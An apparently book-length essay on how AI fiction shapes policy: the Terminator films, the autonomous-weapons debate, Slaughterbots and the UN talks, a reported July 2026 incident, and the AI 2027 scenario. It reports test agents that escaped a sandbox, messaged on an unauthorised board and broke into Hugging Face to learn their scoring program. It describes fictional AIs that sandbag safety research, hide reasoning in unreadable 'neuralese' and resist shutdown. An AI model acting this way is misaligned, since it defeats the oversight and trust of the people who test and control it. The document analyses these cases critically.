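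Of the four tests, the Biden case does well on viewing, passes on timing only because the signing came after the screening, and matches loosely on content. It fails on whether things would have gone differently, since officials were already drafting the order and it would almost certainly have appeared that autumn without the film. Reagan, by contrast, asked a question that his officials then had to answer. Biden may have pushed his staff harder after watching the film, or taken more interest in the sections on loss of control, but Reed didn't claim this, and nobody has pointed to a paragraph that changed.

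Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after he returned to the presidency. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made companies report on their largest models every quarter, but had not finished it when Biden left office. Agencies had already completed many of the order's other tasks. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST to test advanced models, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

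## The Terminator and Slaughterbots in the debate over autonomous weapons

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer called Skynet deliberately starts a nuclear war. Generals, diplomats and reporters still bring up the film when they discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In 2017 campaigners for a ban on these weapons released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, partly because officials kept answering their arguments by saying that Skynet was unlikely.

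### Skynet and the cyborg

Cameron explained very little in the first film. Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, tells Sarah Connor that the military trusted a new defence network, Skynet, to run everything. Skynet became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and started a nuclear war to exterminate them. The survivors fight its machines for decades and are about to win when it sends a T-800 back to 1984 to kill Sarah before she can give birth to the leader of the resistance. The T-800, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, is a metal skeleton covered in living flesh. The characters say the name "Skynet" only twice, according to an essay in the Brazilian newspaper A Gazeta for the film's fortieth anniversary.

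The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), explains how people lose control. Cyberdyne Systems develops a revolutionary processor by studying the remains of the first film's T-800. The military puts Cyberdyne's computers into its stealth bombers, which then fly perfectly without crews. Because of that record, Congress funds Skynet, which goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic defence from humans. It becomes self-aware on 29 August, and its operators panic and try to switch it off. Skynet responds by firing missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home, and three billion people die in the war.

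The time travel leaves the processor's origin unexplained, since nobody in the story ever invents it. The steps before the handover are more believable. A machine does a small job well, so its owners trust it with a larger one, and each decision looks reasonable when they make it. As in *Colossus*, the least plausible step is a government giving up its veto over nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use them.

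Skynet has a better motive in *Terminator 2* (1991) than in *The Terminator* (1984). In the first film, it destroys humanity because it has decided that everyone is a threat, and critics who complain about malevolent machines usually have this version in mind. In the second, it acts because its operators are about to switch it off. This is close to Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, which doesn't require an AI to be self-aware.

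A Gazeta's essay credits Cameron with combining two older figures, the computer that gets out of control and the killer robot. Skynet carries out an AI takeover, while the T-800 is an autonomous weapon that looks up every Sarah Connor in the Los Angeles telephone book and starts killing them in order. These dangers are separate, because a country could build something like the T-800 and keep control of its army, and Skynet could have destroyed most of humanity without any cyborgs. People who argue about "the Terminator" often don't say which danger they mean.

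### How the Terminator became shorthand

In 2019 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked people aged 16 and over which intelligent machines they knew from films, books or comics. According to *AI and science fiction*, a chapter of a master's thesis, 76 per cent named the Terminator. The answers don't show what people expected of real machines, though the thesis presents them as confirmation that the films have had a lasting effect on how the public sees AI. The German Informatics Society, which commissioned the poll, announced in its headline that Germany's best-known AIs were the Terminator and R2-D2, the loyal droid from *Star Wars*, but R2-D2's fame is not a good reason to conclude that Germans expect AI to resemble it.

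Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, also distinguish what people can imagine from what they think likely. The young adults they interviewed could easily describe dystopian AI futures in vivid detail, often in terms borrowed from science fiction.

Newspapers and magazines help keep the Terminator familiar. A Gazeta notes that picture editors routinely put the T-800's chrome skull on articles about AI. The roboticist Ronald Arkin also showed clips from *The Terminator* in a cautionary 2013 lecture called "How NOT to Build a Terminator". The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who has followed the campaign against autonomous weapons since its early days, argued in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that journalists and independent bloggers, rather than the campaign's own organisations, made most of the comparisons with science fiction. However, the campaigners had made the comparison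 easy by naming their coalition the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, enjoyed *The Terminator* when it came out, decades before he became a pessimist about AI. A Gazeta repeats a New Yorker report that he was pleased to see Skynet run on a neural network, because the film made his then unfashionable technology look promising.

### The Terminator conundrum

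General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, brought the Terminator into the Pentagon's vocabulary. In January 2016 he told an audience at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that engineers could already build vehicles that steered themselves through the air, on land and under water, and that this was now the relatively simple part. According to the transcript, Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), he used the term "terminator conundrum" for the question of what to do once such a machine had artificial intelligence and the power to kill. He asked how anyone would know "what's in the vehicle's mind".

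His host, Michael O'Hanlon, pointed out that some weapons already attacked without a person choosing the moment, such as sea mines that explode when they detect a certain sound. Selva answered that these were robotic but not intelligent. An engineer programs the sound into the mine and tests it, so people know what the mine will do. An intelligent weapon might learn what a target looks or sounds like. Selva was willing to let a weapon learn this and find a target, but he wanted a person to decide whether to attack.

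Selva was worried about whether people could predict what an autonomous weapon would do and who would answer for it. The conundrum therefore has little to do with Skynet. A weapon could go years without turning on its own side and still fire on a school bus for reasons that nobody can reconstruct.

Diplomats usually define autonomous weapons differently. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a weapon is autonomous if it picks its target and attacks without anyone approving the strike, whether or not it uses AI. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. By this definition, some of the weapons Selva classes as merely robotic would count as autonomous, but a drone whose pilot chooses every target would not.

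Press coverage emphasized the name more than the distinction. Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016) illustrated its report on Selva's Brookings talk with the robot army from *Terminator 3*. When Selva returned to the subject that August, Garamone (2016), writing for the Defense Department's own news service, began by suggesting that the idea behind the films might not be so far-fetched. Selva had encouraged the comparison by telling his audience that somebody would probably try to unleash "something like a Terminator". A press report reprinted in Hot Air's *The Pentagon's Terminator Conundrum* (2016) calls that phrase a common reference in any discussion of autonomous weapons.

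That August, Selva also said that the United States was about ten years from being able to build a fully independent killing robot, but did not intend to build one. Ten years later, activists say that in some conflicts armed forces have already used drones that find and strike targets by themselves, though not widely, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

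The phrase doesn't seem to have changed American policy. The Pentagon had issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, more than three years before Selva's talk. The directive does not ban such weapons, but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Selva's public position in 2016 was stricter. He wanted a human decision before every attack, though he had doubts about a ban. He thought it worth examining whether international law could stop anyone from building autonomous weapons, but the Washington Examiner's *'Terminator conundrum'* quotes him as saying that "there will be violators" even so.

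Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, used the same film to make a different point when he asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are faster than a human's, even if they are worse (Reynolds 2023, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). Someone who fears a Terminator may want every country to give up such weapons, or may want to make sure that his own country has the best ones, and the film doesn't favour either policy.

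### Whether the film warns or distracts

Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford, spends a chapter of *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020) complaining about what he calls the Terminator narrative of AI. He thinks it focuses attention on a very unlikely uprising and away from harms that are closer. He still takes killer machines seriously, and goes on to discuss autonomous weapons as one of the real dangers of AI.

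Reynolds similarly argues that military officials who picture AI at war as a Terminator overlook software that sorts information, analyses intelligence and suggests targets. Israel's Lavender system is an example. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that it scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The Israeli military says that its analysts examine each proposed target independently. If so, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, but it can still affect who dies, and a debate limited to machines that attack by themselves would leave it out.

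Comparing a system to Skynet can occasionally help people notice it. After Lavender became public, a Reddit user joked that Skynet had arrived and had a pleasant name, and the Associated Press quoted the joke in July 2026. But the joke depends on ignoring the analysts, whose haste or excessive trust in the software may be the main problem.

Cameron defends *The Terminator* as a warning. In 2023 he told the Canadian broadcaster CTV that he had warned everyone in 1984 and they hadn't listened. He said the greatest danger was turning AI into a weapon, because "you have no ability to de-escalate". In 2024 he called the Skynet problem "an actual thing".

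Cameron probably did not mean *The Terminator* as a warning when he made it. The Associated Press article mentions the well-known story that the film began with a fever dream he had. A Gazeta's essay describes it as a thriller about an unstoppable man chasing a frightened woman that barely deals with AI, and quotes Cameron as calling AI "a fantasy" at the time. *Terminator 2* is more plausibly a warning, because its heroes persuade the engineer who is building Skynet's processor to destroy his own work.

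Cameron's argument about de-escalation deserves attention whatever he intended in 1984. If two armies both rely on weapons that respond to each other within seconds, one side's machine could mistake a patrol for an attack and fire, and the other side's machines could fire back before any officer knew about it. This could happen without any machine being self-aware or hostile. The false alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 ended harmlessly because people took a few minutes to check. Accidental escalation is a more plausible danger than Skynet, but the films show little of it because Skynet attacks deliberately.

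### What Young and Carpenter found

Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, has wondered in a book whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Scharre has also found the films useful himself, and titled a set of slides *The Terminator Dilemma*. ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, quotes the passage from his book and goes further, claiming that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers realise, and mostly for the worse. Supporters of the weapons similarly accused campaigners of scaring the public by talking about "killer robots".

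Carpenter and Kevin Young, both at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested these claims in a survey experiment that they published in 2018 and summarised for the political science site Good Authority. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans answered questions about autonomous weapons and reported which films and television series they had seen from a list of popular titles, some of them about killer robots.

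Young and Carpenter showed half of the respondents the list of films before the questions about weapons, so that they had science fiction in mind when they answered. The other half saw the list afterwards. The researchers also tested whether the label mattered by comparing answers about "killer robots" with answers to more neutral wording. An earlier analysis by Carpenter had suggested that the label made no difference.

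| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| "Killer robots" against neutral wording | No significant difference |
| List of films before the weapons questions against after | No significant difference in the whole sample |
| People who had seen many science-fiction films against people who had seen few | The heavy viewers opposed autonomous weapons more |
| List before against after, among the heaviest viewers only | More opposition when the list came first |

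Reminding Americans of science fiction therefore had no clear overall effect on their views, although those who had watched a lot of it were more opposed to the weapons. These results are compatible because the order of the list tested priming, with people randomly assigned to get the reminder, while the difference between heavy and light viewers could come from cultivation or from the kind of person who likes such films.

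openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, which reports Carpenter's earlier survey, says that men were slightly more likely than women to oppose the weapons, and so were highly educated people. If men or graduates also watch more science fiction, some of the correlation would appear even if no film had ever changed anyone's mind. Researchers can adjust for sex and education because they can ask about them, but it is much harder to adjust for a distrust of machines that was there before the viewing.

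The reminder had a stronger effect on the heaviest viewers, perhaps because they had more to remember. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* once may recall only a few details when they see its title on a list of films, while a devoted fan may recall a dozen plots in which an armed machine makes the wrong decision. This result is better evidence that fiction can matter than the correlation alone, because fans were randomly chosen to get the list first. But half of the respondents reported their viewing after answering questions about killer robots, which could have affected which films they remembered seeing.

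The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects. If about 55 per cent of people oppose the weapons, as in Carpenter's earlier survey, and each half of the sample has 500 people, the standard error of the difference between the halves is √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 3.1 percentage points. A difference of less than roughly six points could easily be chance. If the heaviest viewers made up a tenth of the sample, with 50 in each half, the same calculation gives a margin of about 20 points, so the size of the effect among them is very uncertain. (Young and Carpenter's own analysis was more elaborate than this, but it couldn't make the sample larger.)

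A list of titles is also weak exposure to fiction compared with watching a two-hour film. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that mentioning killer robots is enough to scare the public. It is weaker evidence against Scharre's suggestion that Cameron's films have affected the whole debate, because people in both halves of the sample had known those films for years, and researchers cannot find a comparable group of Americans who grew up without them.

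Young and Carpenter had another reason to doubt that the films were responsible. When they let people explain their opinions in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. People don't always know where their opinions come from, so this is only suggestive. Carpenter's earlier survey is stronger evidence, because it found opposition concentrated among well-informed people and members of the military, who presumably know more about weapons than they could learn from films. A later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, found that opposition depends partly on how often people believe the weapons make mistakes. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013), Carpenter also objected that Hollywood films show many kinds of armed robot, some of them decent, and suggested that people think of the uprisings because they already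 worry about machines that kill.

### A film made to win a ban

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a film of less than eight minutes, in November 2017. In it, a cheerful executive presents a palm-sized drone to an audience in the style of a product launch. The drone recognises faces, dodges faster than a person can react and carries three grams of explosive. He sends it at a dummy, and it blows a hole in the forehead. He then promises that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city, "the bad half".

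News reports then describe how unknown attackers sent a swarm into the United States Capitol and killed senators from only one party. Drones next attack universities, hunting students who had shared a video about official corruption. One student is on a call to his mother when the drones break in. The executive returns to explain that his customers can now find an enemy by his data, even by a hashtag. Finally, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that the film shows what would result from combining and shrinking existing technology, and that there is still time to prevent it.

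In *Slaughterbots*, the drones do what they were built to do and the people who send them stay in charge, though nobody else knows who they are. Russell and his colleagues deliberately avoided a takeover story. In *Why You Should Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2018), Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark wrote that they had heard senior defence officials dismiss the risk because their experts did not expect "the Skynet thing". The campaigners had instead been warning that a few people could use such weapons to kill enormous numbers. They wanted a film that would make this clear and show that an autonomous weapon needn't be humanoid, conscious or evil.

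Russell and his colleagues called autonomous weapons potential weapons of mass destruction because they need so few people to operate them, not because the machines are clever. An army that wants to fly 10,000 drones at once, with a pilot for each, has to find 10,000 pilots, some of whom may refuse an order to murder students or may talk about it later. If the drones choose their own targets, a handful of people can launch all 10,000.

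Scharre had attacked the film the month after its release, in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017). He agreed that much of the technology was real and that terrorists might attack people with small drones, but called the film propaganda because its story needs four further things to be true:

- Governments decide to mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No good defence against them exists.
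- Governments can't keep them away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can organise huge, coordinated attacks.

He found none of these realistic. Armies were already working on ways to jam, shoot down and catch small drones, and he said something as simple as chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a treaty would help, since terrorists don't obey treaties and can build a crude drone from parts anyone can buy.

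The makers answered that scale mattered most. A terrorist with a workshop might build a few drones, but killing half a city would take a factory, and a treaty can restrict factories. Russell has often compared a ban to the convention on chemical weapons, which can't stop every poisoner but has led governments to destroy their stockpiles and chemical companies to watch what they sell. The comparison is a fair reply to Scharre's point about treaties, but it offers less reassurance about the drones themselves, because companies sell small drones, cameras and face-recognition software for innocent purposes, and inspectors would have trouble detecting when somebody combined them into a weapon.

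The war in Ukraine has since given some support to both sides of the debate. Ukraine and Russia each make small attack drones in enormous numbers, which suggests that Scharre was too confident about mass production, although they are making them to fight on the battlefield, not to wipe out cities. He was right about simple defences. Soldiers have hung miles of netting over roads to catch drones, and jamming brings down many others. But nets do little to protect people out in the open.

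Russian drone crews have also hunted civilians in and around the city of Kherson. A United Nations commission concluded in 2025 that these attacks were crimes against humanity. They are the closest real events so far to the horror in *Slaughterbots*, but human pilots watched the victims on screens and chose them one at a time, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered most of those drones. The need for pilots did limit how many people Russia could attack at once, and Russell and his colleagues feared that autonomous weapons would remove that limit.

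### From Geneva in 2017 to Geneva in 2026

Campaigners showed *Slaughterbots* in Geneva in November 2017, at an event during talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The film soon had more than two million views online. Many delegates must have known about it, so the film comes close to passing the first of the four tests for a claim about policy.

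The timing gives little support to the idea that *Slaughterbots* drove the diplomatic debate over autonomous weapons. Countries had been discussing these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in December 2016, eleven months before the film came out, they agreed to set up a group of governmental experts. The film was made for that group's first meeting. About twenty countries already supported a ban by then. In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed a set of principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons. No delegation seems to have said that *Slaughterbots* changed its position.

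The makers released a sequel in late 2021, shortly before a conference to review the convention. The members failed to agree on binding rules there. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia, the United States and others had resisted such rules, and that the members sent the subject back to the experts. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text. A representative of Stop Killer Robots called the talks a dead end and wanted willing countries to negotiate elsewhere, as many had done to ban anti-personnel mines.

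António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The experts in Geneva had agreed on elements that rules might contain, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the next review conference open negotiations.

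The conference ended before dawn on 21 November 2026 with a weaker decision. Its members told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument within two years and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 countries favoured binding rules, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. Russia's procedural objections had forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators argued for hours on the last night over a few words.

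Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that a binding treaty was still possible. Tegmark, one of the people behind *Slaughterbots*, complained in the Los Angeles Times that states had settled for talking about the weapons "for the 14th year".

The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Even if *Slaughterbots* had persuaded millions of people in dozens of countries, the Russian delegation could still have objected. Few of the countries that most want a treaty make the most advanced weapons, and the governments that would have to give something up had military reasons for refusing that a film could not change.

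The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and on those that directly target people. The drones in *Slaughterbots* are an extreme example of the second kind, but the Red Cross and other organisations had worried about machines choosing human targets for years before the film. Reports of real drones in Libya and Ukraine later gave diplomats stronger reasons to worry.

*Slaughterbots* brought publicity to the issue and gave campaigners a better example. They can now explain the danger by showing a palm-sized drone that obeys, without mentioning robots that rebel. It is harder to say how many people changed their minds. Bode and colleagues (2024) note in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers still know relatively little about whether such stories influence what different publics think. Russell and his colleagues had hoped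 to repeat the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they believed had directly affected policy. That belief is open to dispute, since Reagan's aide Mark Weinberg denied that films had changed the president's policy on nuclear weapons. In any case, Reagan could act on his own opinion of a film, a power that nobody at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had.

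### Skynet Day

Headlines continued to mention Skynet after *Slaughterbots* came out. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were supposed to be working in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, but they got out and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

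METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave more detail in its *Brief independent investigation*, published that August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Some 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the program that scored their test worked.

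An Associated Press article carried by WTOP was already calling 22 July 2026 "Skynet Day". It began by conceding that James Cameron had warned everyone, then recalled HAL reading the astronauts' lips and the velociraptors of *Jurassic Park* working out how to open a door. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, had told his colleagues to remember the news as the first true AI safety incident. The article said, however, that Skynet was not at hand. Two months later, a piece by Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) for *Cineplexity*, a programme on the American network NPR, had a headline saying that the AI apocalypse felt closer than ever and that "Hollywood saw it coming".

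The comparison is reasonable in some ways. Software did something serious that nobody had ordered, outside the area its makers thought it was confined to, and they learned about it late. Skynet is also a network rather than a single robot, and METR described many agents that pooled their work. People who had heard for years that escaping machines belonged in films had good reason to reconsider.

Skynet attacks people because it believes they threaten it, whereas the agents, on METR's account, were interested in their test and could learn about it from Hugging Face. They resemble the indifferent machine that AI safety researchers describe more than they resemble Skynet. They did not need to become self-aware, although the Associated Press article suggested that such technology was heading that way. They had no missiles, killed nobody and took over only some computers. About 500 of them did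 not join in.

The name also marks the wrong date as the important one. In *Terminator 2*, everyone alive knows when Judgment Day has come. The attack on Hugging Face ended nine days before Skynet Day, and OpenAI took a week after the attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. A company that expects an AI to openly turn on its makers could miss an attack like this one. It would do better to check what its agents are doing during tests, including whether they are exchanging messages that nobody asked them to send.

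## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: warnings written as stories

In two warnings from 2025, the AIs keep working for their makers and hide what they want until nobody can stop them, unlike Skynet, which openly attacks the people who try to switch it off. *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast that five authors put online in April, sets out its assumptions alongside the story, which the forecasters wanted people to check against events. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September, is mostly an argument, with a story in the middle about an AI called Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares warned readers that real events would probably take a different course.

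### OpenBrain and its agents

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the forecast, is a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published a scenario that got many things wrong but correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who leads the all-time rankings of a RAND forecasting project; Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it engaging and whom the others credit with "the fun parts of the story".

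AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company a few months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 AI companies sell unreliable assistants for tasks such as ordering a burrito, but OpenBrain's managers care more about programs that speed up AI research, because whoever automates research first should pull further ahead. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made research on algorithms 50 per cent faster. Agent-2 raises the pace to three times normal in January 2027. In March Agent-3 overtakes the best human programmers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. The pace rises only to four times normal, because the copies must wait for experiments to run on a limited number of computers. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human and raises the pace to about 50 times normal.

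Meanwhile China, short of chips, gathers its best researchers around one company, DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in less than two hours by copying it in pieces from about 25 servers. After that, OpenBrain's leaders can answer any proposal to slow down by pointing out that DeepCent is only months behind.

The plot depends heavily on a change in how Agent-3 reasons. Models like those of 2025 work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning in words that researchers can read. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next. Each list might carry a thousand times as much information as a word, but people can't read it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call this "neuralese". They knew of no leading company that was using it and guessed that it would become worthwhile by April 2027. They also wrote that if AIs kept reasoning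 in honest, readable English, people would notice bad intentions much more easily and the story would be more hopeful.

Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain because of how the company trains it. OpenBrain's written guidelines say its models should be honest, but training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a few checkable subjects the testers can't tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest. Agent-3 learns to please its testers. Agent-4 develops its own aims, roughly to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid a shutdown, and it cares no more about people than most people care about insects. The novels also have indifferent machines, but AI 2027 explains more fully how the machine's goals went wrong.

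Agent-4 sees no reason to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model, which it plans to make loyal to itself. It secretly does poor work on any research that might expose it. The safety team becomes suspicious when the weaker Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been holding back. In October 2027 somebody leaks a memo from the team to the New York Times.

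Real AIs far weaker than Agent-4 broke out sooner, as the OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. AI 2027 had said in a footnote that an escape was possible but not the most likely route for an AI trying to take over.

### Two votes

A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and in the race ending of *AI 2027* it votes 6–4 to do so. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is so good at office politics that it can tell what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. By the end of 2027, senior politicians and generals talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. It convinces the American military that China is building terrible new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The generals overcome their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop, a step General Hartinger had resisted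 when the makers of *WarGames* visited him.

Instead of going to war, the two countries sign a peace treaty proposed by the AIs in 2029 and replace both systems with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1. It serves the two AIs that designed it, though people believe it will look after everyone. Most diseases have cures by then, and people who have lost their jobs live well on a basic income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. Like Butler's and Williamson's humans, the people in this ending lose control by depending on something useful, and the killing comes long after they could have prevented it.

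In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Investigators isolate earlier copies of Agent-4 and question them separately, and the copies contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable model that has to reason in English. Humans stay in control, but only a small committee commands the most powerful AIs in the world.

AI 2027 says that its race ending was written first, with no particular result in mind. It says the slowdown ending was harder to write because it was meant to reach a good outcome from a bad starting point. By that account, the race ending is closer to a forecast, and the slowdown ending is closer to an ordinary plot.

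*AI 2027* recommends neither of its endings. In July 2026 its writers published the policy they did want, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Under that plan, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Larsen told Axios that the dangerous stretch of development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

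### The numbers behind the story

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, then scrapped and rewritten the same way. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which makes it more like a war game than a novel. But someone still had to decide what an AI smarter than every player would do, a task *AI 2027* compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

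AI 2027 was published with supporting studies on computing power, security, the goals that AIs might develop and the speed of progress. It dates each milestone after the first by estimating how long human researchers would need to get there and dividing by how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take people four years and AI makes research ten times faster, it takes about five months. In the race ending, this method takes OpenBrain from a superhuman programmer in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. AI 2027 says the real pace could be up to five times slower or faster, so those nine months could become almost four years or less than two months.

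A novelist would have no reason to publish any of this, and it gives critics something specific to attack. It also shows how easily the title misleads people. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to reach this level, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have happened, were later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 15 per cent chance, every other year less, and the years after 2030 a combined 50 per cent. She could then truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while expecting to wait longer. Lifland's median for the superhuman programmer was 2030. In November 2025, seven months after readers had begun to take the title as a prediction, the authors added a clarifying note to the website.

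Lifland defended the detail in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He accepted the lesson of the conjunction fallacy, that vague claims are more likely to be true than specific ones, but thought it valuable to work out specific possibilities even when each is unlikely. The team had tried to make the story as plausible as it could be with that much detail. This is a reasonable aim as long as readers know about it, but someone who sees only the finished story, with its charts and a counter of OpenBrain's revenue, may mistake the precision for confidence.

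### A curve that reaches infinity

The best-known attack on the forecast is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a physicist who writes as titotal. It focuses on the calculation of when a superhuman AI programmer would arrive. That calculation started from METR's measurements of time horizons, the lengths of task, in human working time, that AIs can complete with a given reliability. METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Many of the forecast's simulations also assumed that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before.

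If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an endless series of doublings takes only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months whatever the AI's starting ability, which also hardly affects when the AI can do very long tasks. An AI that starts with 15-minute tasks needs 13 doublings to reach tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours, which takes 40 × (1 − 0.9^13), or about 30 months. An AI that starts with 15-second tasks, a horizon 60 times shorter, gets there less than five months later. If every doubling took four months, it would get there almost two years later.

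These figures are simplified, but they show titotal's worry that the model would have predicted superhuman programmers fairly soon almost regardless of the evidence about current AIs. He also found that the curve fitted past data poorly, and that a graph the team had shared did not come from the model it was supposed to illustrate.

The AI 2027 team conceded some of these points. They revised the model in July 2025, which moved its median back by about a year and a half, and replaced the faulty graph on the website in December. But they defended the accelerating curve. They argued that an AI that can do everything a skilled person can do has no longest task, so if such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. That is a good argument that the curve eventually bends, but it doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025 or that 10 per cent is the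 right amount.

The critique weakened the model more than the story. Lifland had already set his own median later than the model's to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. But the forecast's claim to be more than fiction rested partly on its calculations, and one of the most important turned out to depend on an assumption based mostly on judgement.

### How reality compared

Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used 75 per cent as his working figure. The table gives some individual results from both reviews.

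| What the authors predicted | What they found |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company earns at a rate of $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | The lead was 2 months at most |
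| China merges its AI research efforts from mid-2026 | They had seen no sign of it by August |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |

The two overall scores aren't strictly comparable, because by August the authors had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They got 65 per cent by averaging groups of related predictions, and 75 per cent when they averaged the predictions individually. They deserve credit for preferring the lower figure, which they did because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power.

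A mistake in AI 2027's model affects how accurate its time-horizon prediction looks. METR's results were at 66 per cent of the pace predicted by the graph first published with AI 2027, but at 104 per cent of the pace predicted by a corrected curve from the same model. Critics and supporters could therefore disagree about whether the prediction was a clear miss or almost exactly right, depending on which curve they used.

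AI 2027's authors marked most of their non-numerical predictions as accurate, such as the one that AI agents would impress people in demonstrations but disappoint them in practice. Those grades are easier to dispute. One reader complained that AI 2027 had never said how often companies would update their models, only that they would do so "frequently". Many other forecasters also overestimated 2025 benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advised against making much of this. Two people can predict the same test scores and still disagree by years about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the tests measure very little.

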